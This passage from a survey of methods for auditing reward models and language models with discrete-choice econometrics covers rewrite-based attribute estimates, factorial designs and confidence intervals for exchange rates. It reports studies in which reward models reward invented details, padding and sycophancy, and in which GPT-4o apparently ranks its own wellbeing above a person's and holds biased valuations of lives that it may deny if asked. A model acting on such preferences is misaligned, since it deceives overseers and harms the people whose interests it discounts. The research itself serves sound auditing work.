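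Wrong signs have turned up elsewhere. *DeepLogit* (2025) tested several models of how people choose a route, and in two of the neural ones, a longer ride made a route more attractive on trips under 40 minutes.

Researchers have responded partly by changing the models. Some now place a network inside the random utility structure instead of replacing that structure, and others penalise slopes with the wrong sign during training. *Neural-Bayesian Structure Learning for Discrete Choice Modeling* (2026) reviews the first approach. One hybrid in the London comparison had the right signs on every test trip, but its accuracy of 72.0 percent was about one point lower than ASU-DNN's.

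The audit itself has improved too. *Deep Learning for the Estimation of Heterogeneous Parameters in Discrete Choice Models* (2024) estimates standard errors for the elasticities from a neural choice model. For travel time, these were only slightly larger than those from a conventional logit, and for some elasticities they were smaller. In *Using machine learning metrics to provide deeper insights into the performance of choice models*, Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) propose a table that shows how a model distributes probability across the options when it is wrong. For all the trips on which people walked, for example, the table gives the average probability that the model assigned to walking, driving and every other mode. Models with similar overall fit can produce quite different tables, because the usual measure of fit, the log-likelihood, depends only on the probability of the chosen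 option.

### From travel modes to text

A reward model scores each response separately, which makes part of the audit easier. Changing response A alters r(A) but not r(B), so the ratio of two probability slopes always equals the ratio of the score slopes, and the complication with the Singapore networks disappears. The check on substitution no longer applies either, because adding a third response cannot change the odds between the first two, whatever the model has learned. Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

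ASU-DNN is the most similar of these travel networks to a reward model because it also scores each option separately. However, it has a separate function for each mode, while a reward model applies one function to all responses. ASU-DNN's poor result in London shows that scoring options separately does not guarantee sensible slopes.

Other items on the list have to be adapted for reward models. Responses have no market shares, because "response A" is a different text each time, whereas "bus" is the same option in every survey question. An auditor could instead compare the model's predicted win rate for the longer response with how often labellers picked it. Measuring social welfare in dollars requires a price attribute, which responses rarely have, so the auditor usually has to express tradeoffs in another unit, such as words per error.

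The largest difference is in the input. The travel networks have an input for the cost of driving, and a computer can differentiate with respect to it. Text has no such input for the number of factual errors. A computer can differentiate the score with respect to the numbers that encode each word, but a small change in those numbers usually produces something that is not text. To measure how much an error lowers the score, the auditor has to write a second version of the response with one more error and change nothing else. The auditor also can't hold everything else at its average, as the researchers did for the demand curves, because there is no average text.

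Retraining a reward model also takes much more computation than retraining a neural choice model. Zhou and colleagues compared 370 model designs on the London data in about 313 hours of processor time, while a single reward model can have billions of parameters. Developers often start every run from the same pretrained language model. That might make the runs agree more closely than the Singapore networks did, or it might lead them all to the same mistakes, which averaging would not remove.

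Finally, labellers usually see two responses at a time, which is enough to learn from, at least when the attributes are simple numbers. Cao, Nock and Davis (2026), in *An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making*, simulated people who chose between two options according to five known rules, such as always going by the most important attribute on which the options clearly differ. Flexible models generally learned the rules better than a plain logit did, and they improved with more training choices. But each option had at most 15 attributes, all drawn at random and independently of each other. Attributes in reward-model data seldom vary independently, because labellers compare responses written by a language model, and these may differ in length, tone, layout and accuracy all at once.

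## Changing one attribute of a text and nothing else

A reward model has no separate input for each attribute, so researchers look for patterns in the scores of existing texts, have a language model rewrite a text to change one attribute, or write a set of texts in which several attributes vary independently.

### Measuring attributes in existing texts

The easiest method is to label responses for an attribute and compare the average score of those that have it with the average of those that lack it. Code can supply some of the labels. For example, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters and counts paragraphs by their line breaks. Attributes such as politeness require judgment, so another language model usually labels them, and its mistakes affect the results.

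Attributes of a text occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Suppose the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will then seem to reward positive sentiment. A regression can adjust for typos, or any other attribute, only if someone thought to measure it.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, ran an unusually thorough regression of this kind. They used two datasets of human choices between pairs of responses, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs). They trained the same small reward model separately on 25 overlapping subsets of each dataset, so that every pair was in 20 subsets and missing from five. For each pair, they calculated the average probability that the models trained on it assigned to the human choice, and the same average for the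 models not trained on it. They then predicted these averages from the differences between the two responses on 84 features, most labelled by language models, plus facts about the users and the responses.

For unseen pairs, the features explained 52 percent of the variation in PRISM and 38 percent in Community. The models relied more on length and compliance with the user's request for unseen pairs than for training pairs. When people preferred the simpler response, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only if they had trained on it.

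In PRISM, the best predictor was which of 21 language models had written each response. This makes it hard to isolate the effect of an attribute such as politeness, because a polite response may score well for some other trait common to that model's responses. Verhoeven and colleagues warn that their results show associations, not causation.

### Why one rewrite is not enough

A rewrite holds the prompt and most of the text fixed, and researchers can specify what must not change. In *VoirDire* (2026), a study of language models used as judges, the instructions for shortening a review require the rewriting model to keep every fact, number, name and claim.

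Language models told to change one attribute of a text do not always keep the rest the same. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), four researchers checked rewrites of 282 claims and judged that 81.8 percent kept the original meaning. That figure is uncertain because the four agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (a kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement).

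A rewrite that keeps the meaning can still change other things. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it has been told to do. To show the consequences, they chose an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model called FsfairX scored it at −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, as "Great to see some of my favorite stars", the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the two texts would suggest that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points, but the rewrite also corrected the typos.

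The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to start with a vowel again. The result, "It was great to see some of my favorite stars", also scored −5.6. Neither rewritten text has typos, so comparing them gives the correct estimate of zero.

### How RATE works

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. Write r(y) for the score of response y, and Re(y, 1) or Re(y, 0) for a rewrite of y that has or lacks the attribute. The estimated effect is

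r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if y has the attribute

r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

The average over all responses estimates the attribute's overall effect on the score. The average for responses that have the attribute can differ from the average for those that lack it. For example, making a helpful answer unhelpful may lower its score by more than making an unhelpful answer helpful would raise it.

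To see why the method works, suppose that the score is a sum A + B. A depends on the target attribute and on everything that the rewriter leaves alone, such as the topic. B depends on what the rewriter might alter by accident, such as typos. For a response that has the attribute, the effect that RATE estimates is

A(with) − A(without) + B(second rewrite) − B(first rewrite)

If accidental changes are equally likely in both directions, the two B terms cancel on average and leave the true effect. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would instead leave B(original) − B(first rewrite), which was the two-point penalty for typos in the film review.

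The argument needs two assumptions, and both can fail. The first is that A and B are additive. The large joint effect of headers and lists described in the first section shows that attributes can interact, so a rewriter that tidies formatting might cause errors that don't cancel.

The second is that the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. One published sample lists what a degree in criminal justice enables a graduate to do. To make it negative, GPT-4o changed "able" to "unable". The score from another reward model, ArmoRM, fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE attributes the gap of 0.070 between the two rewrites to sentiment, but much of it probably comes from the answer having become false. Reber and colleagues suggest checking for accidental changes by comparing the scores of the originals with those of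 the double rewrites. Here the two scores are almost equal, so the check would not detect the problem.

### Testing the method

In the vowel experiment, RATE's estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added. They ran two other tests with known or partly known answers.

In one experiment, a classifier that detects positive sentiment stood in for the reward model. Length should have almost no effect on its output. The researchers resampled film reviews to strengthen the correlation between length and sentiment, until every long review was positive and every short one negative. As the correlation grew, the simple comparison of averages changed with it and the single-rewrite estimate drifted below zero, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

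The other test used ArmoRM and 5,148 responses with human ratings for helpfulness and complexity. Nobody knows the true effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's score, but it should not depend on which responses are in the sample. As the researchers strengthened the link between helpfulness and complexity, the estimate from the simple comparison grew, while the rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly constant.

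These are good tests of errors like typo correction, but none involves a change that reverses along with the target attribute, as the truth of the criminal justice answer did.

### Is length bias real?

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to several leading reward models. The simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT had designed one of the models to correct several suspected biases in FsfairX, including a preference for long responses. By RATE's estimate, this model reduced the length bias less than the simple comparison suggested, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

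They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of how people have measured it. They print excerpts from eight randomly chosen answers, with ArmoRM scores that show how this could happen. When we compare each original with its first rewrite, the longer text scores higher in all eight cases, by 0.019 on average. When we compare the two rewrites, the longer text scores higher in only five, by an average of 0.002. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect, but in these eight, most of the apparent reward for length came from other changes GPT-4o had made.

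Other evidence suggests that the bias is real. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues) measured it in five strong reward models and found that it persists. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's double rewrites to make pairs of responses, and the wordier version still won 60.1 percent of the time.

Part of the disagreement may be about what "longer" means. To illustrate length, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The new version recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, so it contains more information and more jargon as well as more words. A reward model could reasonably score useful detail above padding, so an auditor has to decide which of the two to add.

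### Comparing the effect with human votes

A reward model that favours an attribute is not necessarily wrong, because people may favour it too. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected human judgments on five attributes: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. They used 100 pairs per attribute and collected three judgments on each pair. They tested four reward models with the same training data.

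The structured version won 89.5 percent of the time, though the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because a majority of three people is a noisy measure. But across all the attributes, having more of the attribute had a correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's preferences and −0.12 with people's.

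A slight preference for jargon in the training data may have been enough to cause this. When only one of two training responses contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. The researchers then trained the models further on pairs in which the losing response had been rewritten to contain one of the flaws. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for structure, where the models had already matched people well.

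Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, dealt with accidental changes differently. They rewrote each original twice, once to have the attribute and once to lack it, and used rewriters from three companies so that the quirks of any one would matter less. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, which then topped the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. It gave responses higher scores for containing lists when users asked for a how-to guide, but not across a broad mix of prompts, so a single figure for the effect of lists would mislead.

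Another test used prompts about events that never happened. Adding invented details to the answer raised the score by an average of 2.52 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that lead corresponds to a 93 percent chance of being preferred. A language model acting as judge chose the answer with invented details only 16 percent of the time.

### Which changes would reverse a preference?

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) starts with a pair of responses that a reward model has ranked. GPT-4o finds the words relevant to one of 15 attributes, such as harmlessness or clarity, and uses them to guide edits that make the winner worse or the loser better. If the ranking flips, the attribute counts as strongly relevant to the preference.

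They found edits that could reverse the ranking from either side for 69 percent of the pairs in a dataset about harmlessness, 80 percent in one about helpfulness and 33 percent in a third, HelpSteer2. Two less targeted editing methods never exceeded 26 percent. Only one of the three reward models had trained on the harmlessness data, and as expected, its rankings were the easiest to reverse by making the winner more harmful. One surprise was that, in a conversation about betting on dog fights, this model scored a refusal higher after GPT-4o made it disrespectful.

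The share of rankings that flip is a poor measure of an effect's size. An edit that lowers the score by 0.8 points reverses a lead of 0.5 but not a lead of 2, so the same effect looks stronger in a dataset where paired responses have close scores. This may be why flips were rarer in HelpSteer2, where the researchers had kept only pairs in which one response was better on every rated quality. The method also relies on single rewrites, so incidental changes such as corrected typos can contribute to a flip.

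He, Wu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *RewardExplainer*. An explanation passes only if adding the feature it names to the lower-scoring response raises its score and removing the feature from the higher-scoring response lowers its score. Explanations drawn from Jiang and colleagues' fixed list passed only 19 to 23 percent of the time. He, Wu and colleagues trained a language model to propose more specific features, such as breaking a process into ordered steps, and explanations using these features passed 38 to 48 percent of the time.

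A researcher can also use a reward model's own rankings to choose which attributes to test. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model at OpenAI to write grading instructions that would lead a judge to the same preferences as a given reward model. For a reward model trained on the choices of ordinary users, the best instructions reproduced about 76 percent of its preferences on new pairs. According to one set of instructions, the model valued concrete, usable content highly "even if minor inaccuracies" were present. The instructions don't give a rate for this tradeoff between usable content and accuracy, so an auditor has to vary both attributes to measure it.

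### A factorial design for errors and length

*From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes a standard way market researchers do this. In a conjoint survey, each product is a bundle of attributes, such as price and battery life, and each attribute takes one of a few levels. The researcher combines the levels so that the attributes vary independently, then can estimate each attribute's effect separately.

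The smallest such design for text has two attributes with two levels each. For example, the original text could be a correct 400-word answer about the Apollo programme. Changing the year of the first Moon landing from 1969 to 1959 adds an error, and appending a fixed 200-word passage that doesn't mention the date adds length. The original, each edit alone, and both edits together make four versions. The rest of the wording stays identical because no language model has to rewrite anything. The scores below are invented.

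| Version | Score | Difference from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 400 words, no error | 1.2 | |
| 400 words, one error | 0.0 | −1.2 |
| 600 words, no error | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| 600 words, one error | 0.9 | −0.3 |

If the two effects were additive, the last difference would be −1.2 + 0.6 = −0.6. It is −0.3, so the interaction is +0.3. The error lowers the score by 1.2 points in the short answer but by only 0.9 in the long one, so any exchange rate between errors and length will depend on which answer the auditor starts from.

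One answer is weak evidence because the reward model's score may depend on incidental details of its wording. If these details add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each score, the interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard deviation of 1.0. An auditor would then need about 90 prompts to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true interaction of 0.3 at the 5 percent significance level.

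The auditor should use the raw score that enters the Bradley–Terry formula, because a nonlinear increasing transformation of the scores keeps their ranking but can create or remove an interaction of this kind. The transformation cannot remove a reversal, such as an error that lowers the scores of short answers and raises the scores of long ones.

The header and list deletions from the first section have this four-version structure. Deleting both headers and lists lowered the score by 0.283 standard deviations more than the sum of the two separate effects. This interaction was larger than either effect alone.

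Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, crossed errors with length, though their judges were people and language models instead of reward models. They had GPT-4 answer 40 questions in 12 ways, corrected the answers by hand where it had not followed instructions, and collected comparisons between all the versions. They summarised the results as Elo ratings, as in chess. Elo is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. These are the ratings based on GPT-4's judgments.

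| Factual errors | About 100 words | About 50 words | Gain from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1482 | 1096 | 386 |
| One minor | 1415 | 988 | 427 |
| About three minor | 1206 | 851 | 355 |
| About three major | 861 | 710 | 151 |

In GPT-4's ratings, the extra 50 words multiplied an answer's odds of winning by about nine when it was correct, but only by about 2.4 when it had several major errors. Ratings from Claude-1, crowd workers and experts show a smaller interaction in the same direction. GPT-4 also rated the longer answers with three minor errors above the short correct ones.

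Both judges are old models. GPT-4 also wrote each version from scratch, so the versions differ in more than errors and length, a weakness that the Moon landing example avoids. In one set, the correct answer about coping with stress recommends exercise and a healthy diet, while the version with minor errors suggests tennis and running a marathon.

Each added two-level attribute doubles the number of versions, so five attributes make 32 versions of every response. A well-chosen set of 16 is enough to estimate the separate effects and all the interactions between pairs, provided that interactions among three or more attributes are negligible. With only eight versions, the separate effects are mixed up with the interactions between pairs, which is risky for reward models if interactions as large as the one between headers and lists are common.

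### Edits that produce strange texts

Some attributes cannot vary alone. Making an answer more helpful almost always changes its content, length or clarity too, so the wording of the rewrite instruction defines what "helpful" means. Other attributes do not apply to some texts. When GPT-4o was told to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it wrote a question about whether the user wanted them to be "annoyingly the same size".

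Edited texts can also differ from anything in the reward model's training data, so its scores for them may be less reliable. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people favoured structure more, and jargon less, in the edited pairs than in the ordinary training pairs, perhaps because an attribute stands out when nothing else changes.

The choice of rewriter also matters. The writer's identity strongly predicted preferences in Verhoeven and colleagues' regression, so a rewrite by GPT-4o may move a response into a style that the reward model scores differently. RATE compares two texts in that style, which removes the style's direct effect from the estimate. But if the style changes how much an attribute matters, the estimate holds only for text that sounds like GPT-4o. An auditor who wants to predict what a particular language model will learn should start from that model's own responses and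 make the smallest edits that change the attribute.

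## Measuring marginal rates of substitution

An auditor can use a set of edited texts to estimate a model's marginal rate of substitution between two attributes. The last step is division, which helped make the Singapore networks' values of time so erratic.

### Two ways to estimate a rate

The auditor can measure the marginal rate of substitution directly from a reward model's scores. The auditor scores a response, a version with an added factual error, and another version with a hundred extra words instead. The rate for that response is the fall in score from the error divided by the rise from the extra words.

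The auditor then repeats this on many prompts. Suppose that across 100 prompts an error lowers the score by 1.2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2.0, and a hundred extra words raise it by 0.3 points, with a standard deviation of 1.0. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is one tenth of the standard deviation, so the standard errors are 0.2 and 0.1. The rate is 1.2 / 0.3 = 4, or 400 words per error.

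Averaging the effects before dividing them matters. Suppose an error lowers the reward by 1.2 points on each of three prompts, while a hundred extra words raise it by 0.50, 0.39 and 0.01 points. Dividing the average effects gives 400 words per error. Dividing prompt by prompt and then averaging the ratios gives 4,183, nearly all of it from the third prompt, where length hardly affects the reward.

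A pairwise judge gives choices instead of scores, so the auditor needs a logit. They write pairs of responses in which errors and length vary independently, record which response the judge picks, and fit

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + w₁ × extra errors in A + w₂ × extra length of A)))

The constant c absorbs any tendency to favour the response that comes first. The marginal rate of substitution is −w₁ / w₂, so the scale of the weights cancels. The same method works on a reward model's choices, but it discards the size of each score gap, so a linear regression of score gaps on attribute differences makes better use of the data.

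The two methods can disagree even when both are done well, because local score changes give the rate near particular texts, whereas a logit fits a single rate to every pair in the design. A logit also fails when the judge is too consistent, a problem called perfect separation. If the response with fewer errors always wins, whatever its length, a larger weight on errors always fits better, so the best-fitting weight is infinite.

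### Choosing a unit when nothing has a price

The numeraire is the attribute whose units economists use to value all the others. In transport studies it is nearly always money, which works well because travellers agree that paying less is better, fares can change in small steps, and a dollar is the same amount whether it is spent on the bus or the car.

Text has no attribute this convenient. Length comes in small steps and is easy to edit, but there is no agreement on whether longer is better, and the double rewrites in the previous section suggested that length has little effect on some reward models. Errors are agreed to be bad and usually have a larger effect, but they come in whole numbers, and a wrong year is not equivalent to a wrong drug dose. An auditor who uses errors should stick to one kind, such as one wrong year in a history answer. Asking for dollar values directly is also possible,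 but it measures stated values rather than choices.

The choice of unit affects how precise each figure is, but not how two other attributes compare. If an error offsets 400 words and a rude sentence offsets 200, the rude sentence is worth half an error in any unit. In the example above, the effect of an error is six standard errors from zero and the effect of length is only three, so the effect of an error is the safer denominator.

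### How uncertain is a rate of 4?

The usual way to attach an interval to a ratio is the delta method, which treats the ratio as if it were a straight-line function of its two parts near the estimate. For uncorrelated estimates, the squared relative errors add up:

relative error = √((0.2/1.2)² + (0.1/0.3)²) = 0.37

The standard error of the rate is therefore 4 × 0.37 ≈ 1.49. The 95 percent interval (±1.96 standard errors) is 1.1 to 6.9. Four fifths of the variance comes from the denominator.

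That interval is symmetric, but the uncertainty in a ratio is asymmetric. If the true effect of length is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the rate rises from 4 to 12, whereas if it is 0.5, the rate falls only to 2.4.

Fieller's method avoids the approximation by testing each candidate rate R. If R is the true rate, then 1.2 − 0.3R should be zero apart from noise, and its standard error is √(0.2² + R² × 0.1²). The auditor keeps every R for which 1.2 − 0.3R lies within 1.96 standard errors of zero. A rate of 10 gives −1.8, which is 1.8 standard errors from zero, so it is kept. A rate of 1.5 is excluded because it gives 0.75, which is 3.0 standard errors from zero, although the delta interval includes it. Squaring the condition gives a quadratic in R whose roots, 2.1 and 11.9, are the ends of the interval.

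The table gives both intervals, in hundreds of words per error, for this example and three variations on it.

| Case | Delta method | Fieller's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts | 1.1 to 6.9 | 2.1 to 11.9 |
| 400 prompts | 2.5 to 5.5 | 2.9 to 6.1 |
| 100 prompts, estimates correlated at 0.5 | 0.5 to 7.5 | 1.8 to 13.6 |
| 100 prompts, standard error of length effect 0.16 | −0.4 to 8.4 | Above 1.8, or below −88 |

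The correlated case arises in a regression when longer responses tend to have fewer errors, which makes the two effects harder to separate. In the last row, the effect of length is no longer distinguishable from zero at the 5 percent level. If length has no effect, no number of extra words can make up for an error, so the rate has no upper limit. Fieller's method allows for this possibility by giving an unbounded confidence set, while the delta method still gives a finite interval.

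The delta method also gives a different answer when the auditor inverts the ratio. Its interval for errors per hundred words is 0.07 to 0.43, which converts back to between 2.3 and 14.8 hundred words per error. Fieller's method gives equivalent intervals for both ratios. Neither method accounts for differences between training runs, which were large in the Singapore networks, because both treat the model as fixed and measure only the uncertainty from sampling prompts.

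### Testing whether a rate makes sense

An auditor should check the sign of each effect before dividing one by the other. An error should lower the score, but if its effect and the numeraire's both have the wrong sign, the signs cancel and the ratio looks normal.

The size of a marginal rate of substitution is harder to judge, because factual errors have no market price. Sometimes logic limits what the rate can be. Otherwise the auditor has to compare the model's rate with the rate implied by human choices on the same texts. Even then, a difference between the two may reflect the labellers' haste more than a fault in the model.

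To check stability, the auditor estimates the rate separately for groups of prompts. Suppose an error lowers the reward by 1.8 points on medical prompts and everything else stays as before, so the medical rate is 600 words per error. Fieller's logic gives a quick test of whether that rate differs from 400. The quantity 1.8 − 0.3 × 4 is 0.6, with a standard error of 0.45, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The result therefore doesn't support a claim that the model penalizes errors more heavily on medical prompts.

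A rate can also change with the level of an attribute, and often it should. Economists usually expect that the more someone has of a thing, the less they will give up for another unit of it. A weighted sum rules this out, since it takes as many extra words to offset the tenth error as the first, and an extra word adds as much value to a 2,000-word answer as to a 50-word one.

Suppose the true score has diminishing returns to length:

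score = −1.2 × errors + 1.2 × ln(length in hundreds of words)

For a 400-word response, the slope with respect to length is 0.3 per hundred words, so the local rate is again 400 words per error. For an 800-word response, it is 800. These rates apply only to very small changes. To offset a whole error, the response has to grow by a factor of 2.72, which means 687 extra words for the 400-word response and 1,375 for the 800-word one. An auditor who fits a weighted sum to this model will get a single rate that depends mostly on the length of the test responses, so a second auditor with shorter responses will get a lower one.

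A constant rate is a strong assumption, and a changing rate is not by itself a failure. In Wu and Aji's study, for example, GPT-4's ratings rose less with extra length when an answer had major errors, which is a reasonable way to treat padding around falsehoods. Auditors can best avoid explaining away every result by listing beforehand which changes would be reasonable. The list would include a larger penalty for errors in medical answers, but not a penalty that changes with the user's name.

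### What language models pay for a hotel room

The fullest published example of the logit estimator concerns language models choosing on a user's behalf, not reward models. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) copied the design of a survey that Masiero and colleagues ran for a hotel in Hong Kong in 2015. The rooms differ in view, floor, price, and which of four extras they include. The researchers randomly paired the 480 possible rooms into 240 dilemmas. The prompt told the model that the user relied on it for every decision and that it must answer A or B.

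They fitted a logit to each model's 240 choices and computed its willingness to pay, which is the MRS between an attribute and money. They standardised the attributes before fitting, so the calculation has to convert back to the original units. GPT-4o's coefficients were 3.72 for access to the hotel's club and −3.12 for price. The standard deviation is about HK$566 for price and 0.5 for club access, so club access is worth (3.72 / 3.12) × (566 / 0.5), or about HK$1,349.

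Each cell of the table gives two values in Hong Kong dollars, one from the original dilemmas and one after the researchers swapped options A and B.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| One floor higher | 8 / 28 | 11 / 4 | 11 / 11 | 22 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
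| Wine and beer in minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

All the estimates have the expected sign, though this is partly due to selection. The researchers also tried four smaller models but excluded them because their choices fitted a logit poorly, favoured whichever option came first, or implied a preference for higher prices.

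The sizes of the estimates are less reassuring. Llama's choices imply that it would pay HK$1,616 for free cancellation, which is more than the cheapest room costs and therefore more than a refund on that room could return. Its figure for club access exceeds HK$1,600, the difference between the lowest and highest room prices, and is therefore an extrapolation. Reusens and colleagues treat the human figures as a reference rather than the right answer, which is fair, since those figures cover only guests of one hotel in 2015. However, model choices also missed human tradeoffs in a large survey about online delivery. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, found that logit coefficients from uncorrected language-model choices were further from the full human results than coefficients from a small human sample alone. Correcting the model's choices with that sample brought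 the coefficients closer to the full human results.

Option order mattered most where the evidence was weakest. GPT-4o's coefficient for the view was not significantly different from zero in the original order, and its value tripled after the swap. Dividing the logit's constant for option B by the price coefficient expresses the order effect in money. Llama's constant was −1.98 against option B, which gives about HK$957, so moving a room from first to second place lowered its estimated utility more than removing the harbour view did. The same calculation gives about HK$103 for Gemini.

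In Llama's swapped run, the published coefficients for view and floor, 0.53 and 0.28, do not reproduce the published values of HK$193 and HK$28. Exchanging the two coefficients does, so their rows were probably transposed.

Gemini's coefficients are all large because its choices follow the attributes with little unexplained variation. Its price coefficient, −13.25, is more than ten times Llama's −1.17, but price does not count ten times as much relative to the other attributes.

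Information about the user changed the values far more than order did. When the prompt described three earlier stays in which the user had picked the more expensive room, the value of club access rose by a factor of 6.4 for Llama, 8.5 for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini. A good assistant should show some increase. But changes in wording that carried no such information also moved the values, and *Cash or Comfort?* (2025) reports that the prices models put on inconvenience shift with the language of the prompt.

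Describing the user as a business traveller whose company pays for everything raised Gemini's value for club access to HK$92,562, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. Its other five values rose by factors of 26 to 131. Because all six rose so sharply together, the likely cause is their shared denominator, the price coefficient. Price had almost stopped affecting Gemini's choices, which is a sensible reading of the instruction, but willingness to pay stops being meaningful as the price coefficient nears zero. When the researchers added three expensive past choices, the coefficient became positive and every value changed sign.

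When told instead that the user was a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini always chose the cheaper room, so the logit had no finite solution. Llama and GPT-4o chose the cheaper room in more than 95 percent of dilemmas. Their choices therefore contained little information about anything else, and Llama's estimate for club access was −HK$190.

### Exchange rates between human lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) used similar methods on much graver choices, again with language models rather than reward models. They showed a model two statements about the world, such as a number of people from some country being saved from a terminal illness, and asked which implied state of the world it would prefer, allowing only A or B as an answer. They presented the statements in both orders and fitted a random utility model with normally distributed noise, which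 gives each outcome its own average utility.

To get exchange rates, they then fitted a curve to the utilities of saving N people from country X:

U = a × ln(N) + b

Both a and b can differ between countries. Two packages are worth the same when their utilities are equal. If two countries share the same a, the number of lives in one country worth the same as one life in the other is exp(gap in b / a), whatever the size of the packages. If their a values differ, the rate changes with the numbers of lives, so any single figure depends on the quantity chosen.

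By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues describe these as deeply ingrained biases that the model may deny if asked directly.

The division now sits inside an exponential, which makes the rate even more fragile than a willingness to pay. If the gap in b is 0.69, the rate is 3.2 when a is 0.6, 10 when a is 0.3, and 100 when a is 0.15. Since a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of lives, a model that responds only weakly to that number will produce extreme exchange rates from a mild preference between countries.

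The robustness checks do not settle this. Mazeika and colleagues repeated the questions in seven languages, with typos, with different option labels and in the middle of long programming tasks, and GPT-4o's utilities correlated strongly across versions. But a correlation over very different outcomes mostly reflects the large gaps between them. The much smaller gaps between countries, and therefore the exchange rates, could change considerably while the correlation stayed high.

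The model's choices may also reflect a judgment about which news is more welcome, rather than a decision about whom to save. The prompt presents each option as an observation about the world and asks which implied state is better, and news that someone in a given country was saved can carry information about conditions there.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of forcing a choice. GPT-4o rated every pairing of the same 11 countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, it favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it picked the middle every time.

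A random utility model can represent indifference in a forced choice, because an indifferent chooser should split evenly when results are averaged over both orders of the options. The uneven results suggest that some tendency exists, and the neutral answers could be a polite default that conceals it. But a chooser that would give up ten lives for one should have a strong preference even when offered a neutral option, so the experiment is strong evidence against the size of the published rates and weaker evidence against their ranking.

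A later replication also supports the ranking. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted the same kind of model to the choices of seven newer language models about religions, animal species, countries and policies. A single ranking for each language model and topic predicted an average of 94.4 percent of held-out choices, and at least 88.9 percent in every case.

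They then tested whether the rankings affect what the models do. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imagined competition whose sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the entry won. Each of 8,400 pairs contained one entry written for an outcome the model had ranked high and one written for an outcome it had ranked low. Judges who could not see the outcomes preferred the entry for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time (95 percent interval, 48.7 to 53.6).

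The models had room to do better, since entries written after a plain appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons against entries written without one. The stakes also had some effect, as entries won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against entries with no stated cause when success would fund something plainly harmful. But the differences within a model's own ranking had no detectable effect on the quality of its writing. A model might still follow its ranking in other kinds of behaviour, such as allocating a budget between two hospitals.

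### Helpfulness against harmlessness in reward models

Developers of reward models care most about the tradeoff between giving users what they ask for and avoiding harm. Some developers add the scores of two separate models, one for each goal. The scales of these scores are arbitrary, so the weights alone do not give the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm, and equal weights do not mean equal importance. For example, doubling every helpfulness score while keeping the same weights would halve the influence of harm on the total relative to helpfulness.

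Other developers train one model on both kinds of comparison, so the rate depends on the data. To study what happens inside such models, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models, a third on comparisons about helpfulness, a third on comparisons about harmlessness and a third on both. XSTest, one of their benchmarks, contains dangerous requests that a model should refuse and safe ones that only sound dangerous. These are the average percentages of pairs that each kind of model ranked correctly.

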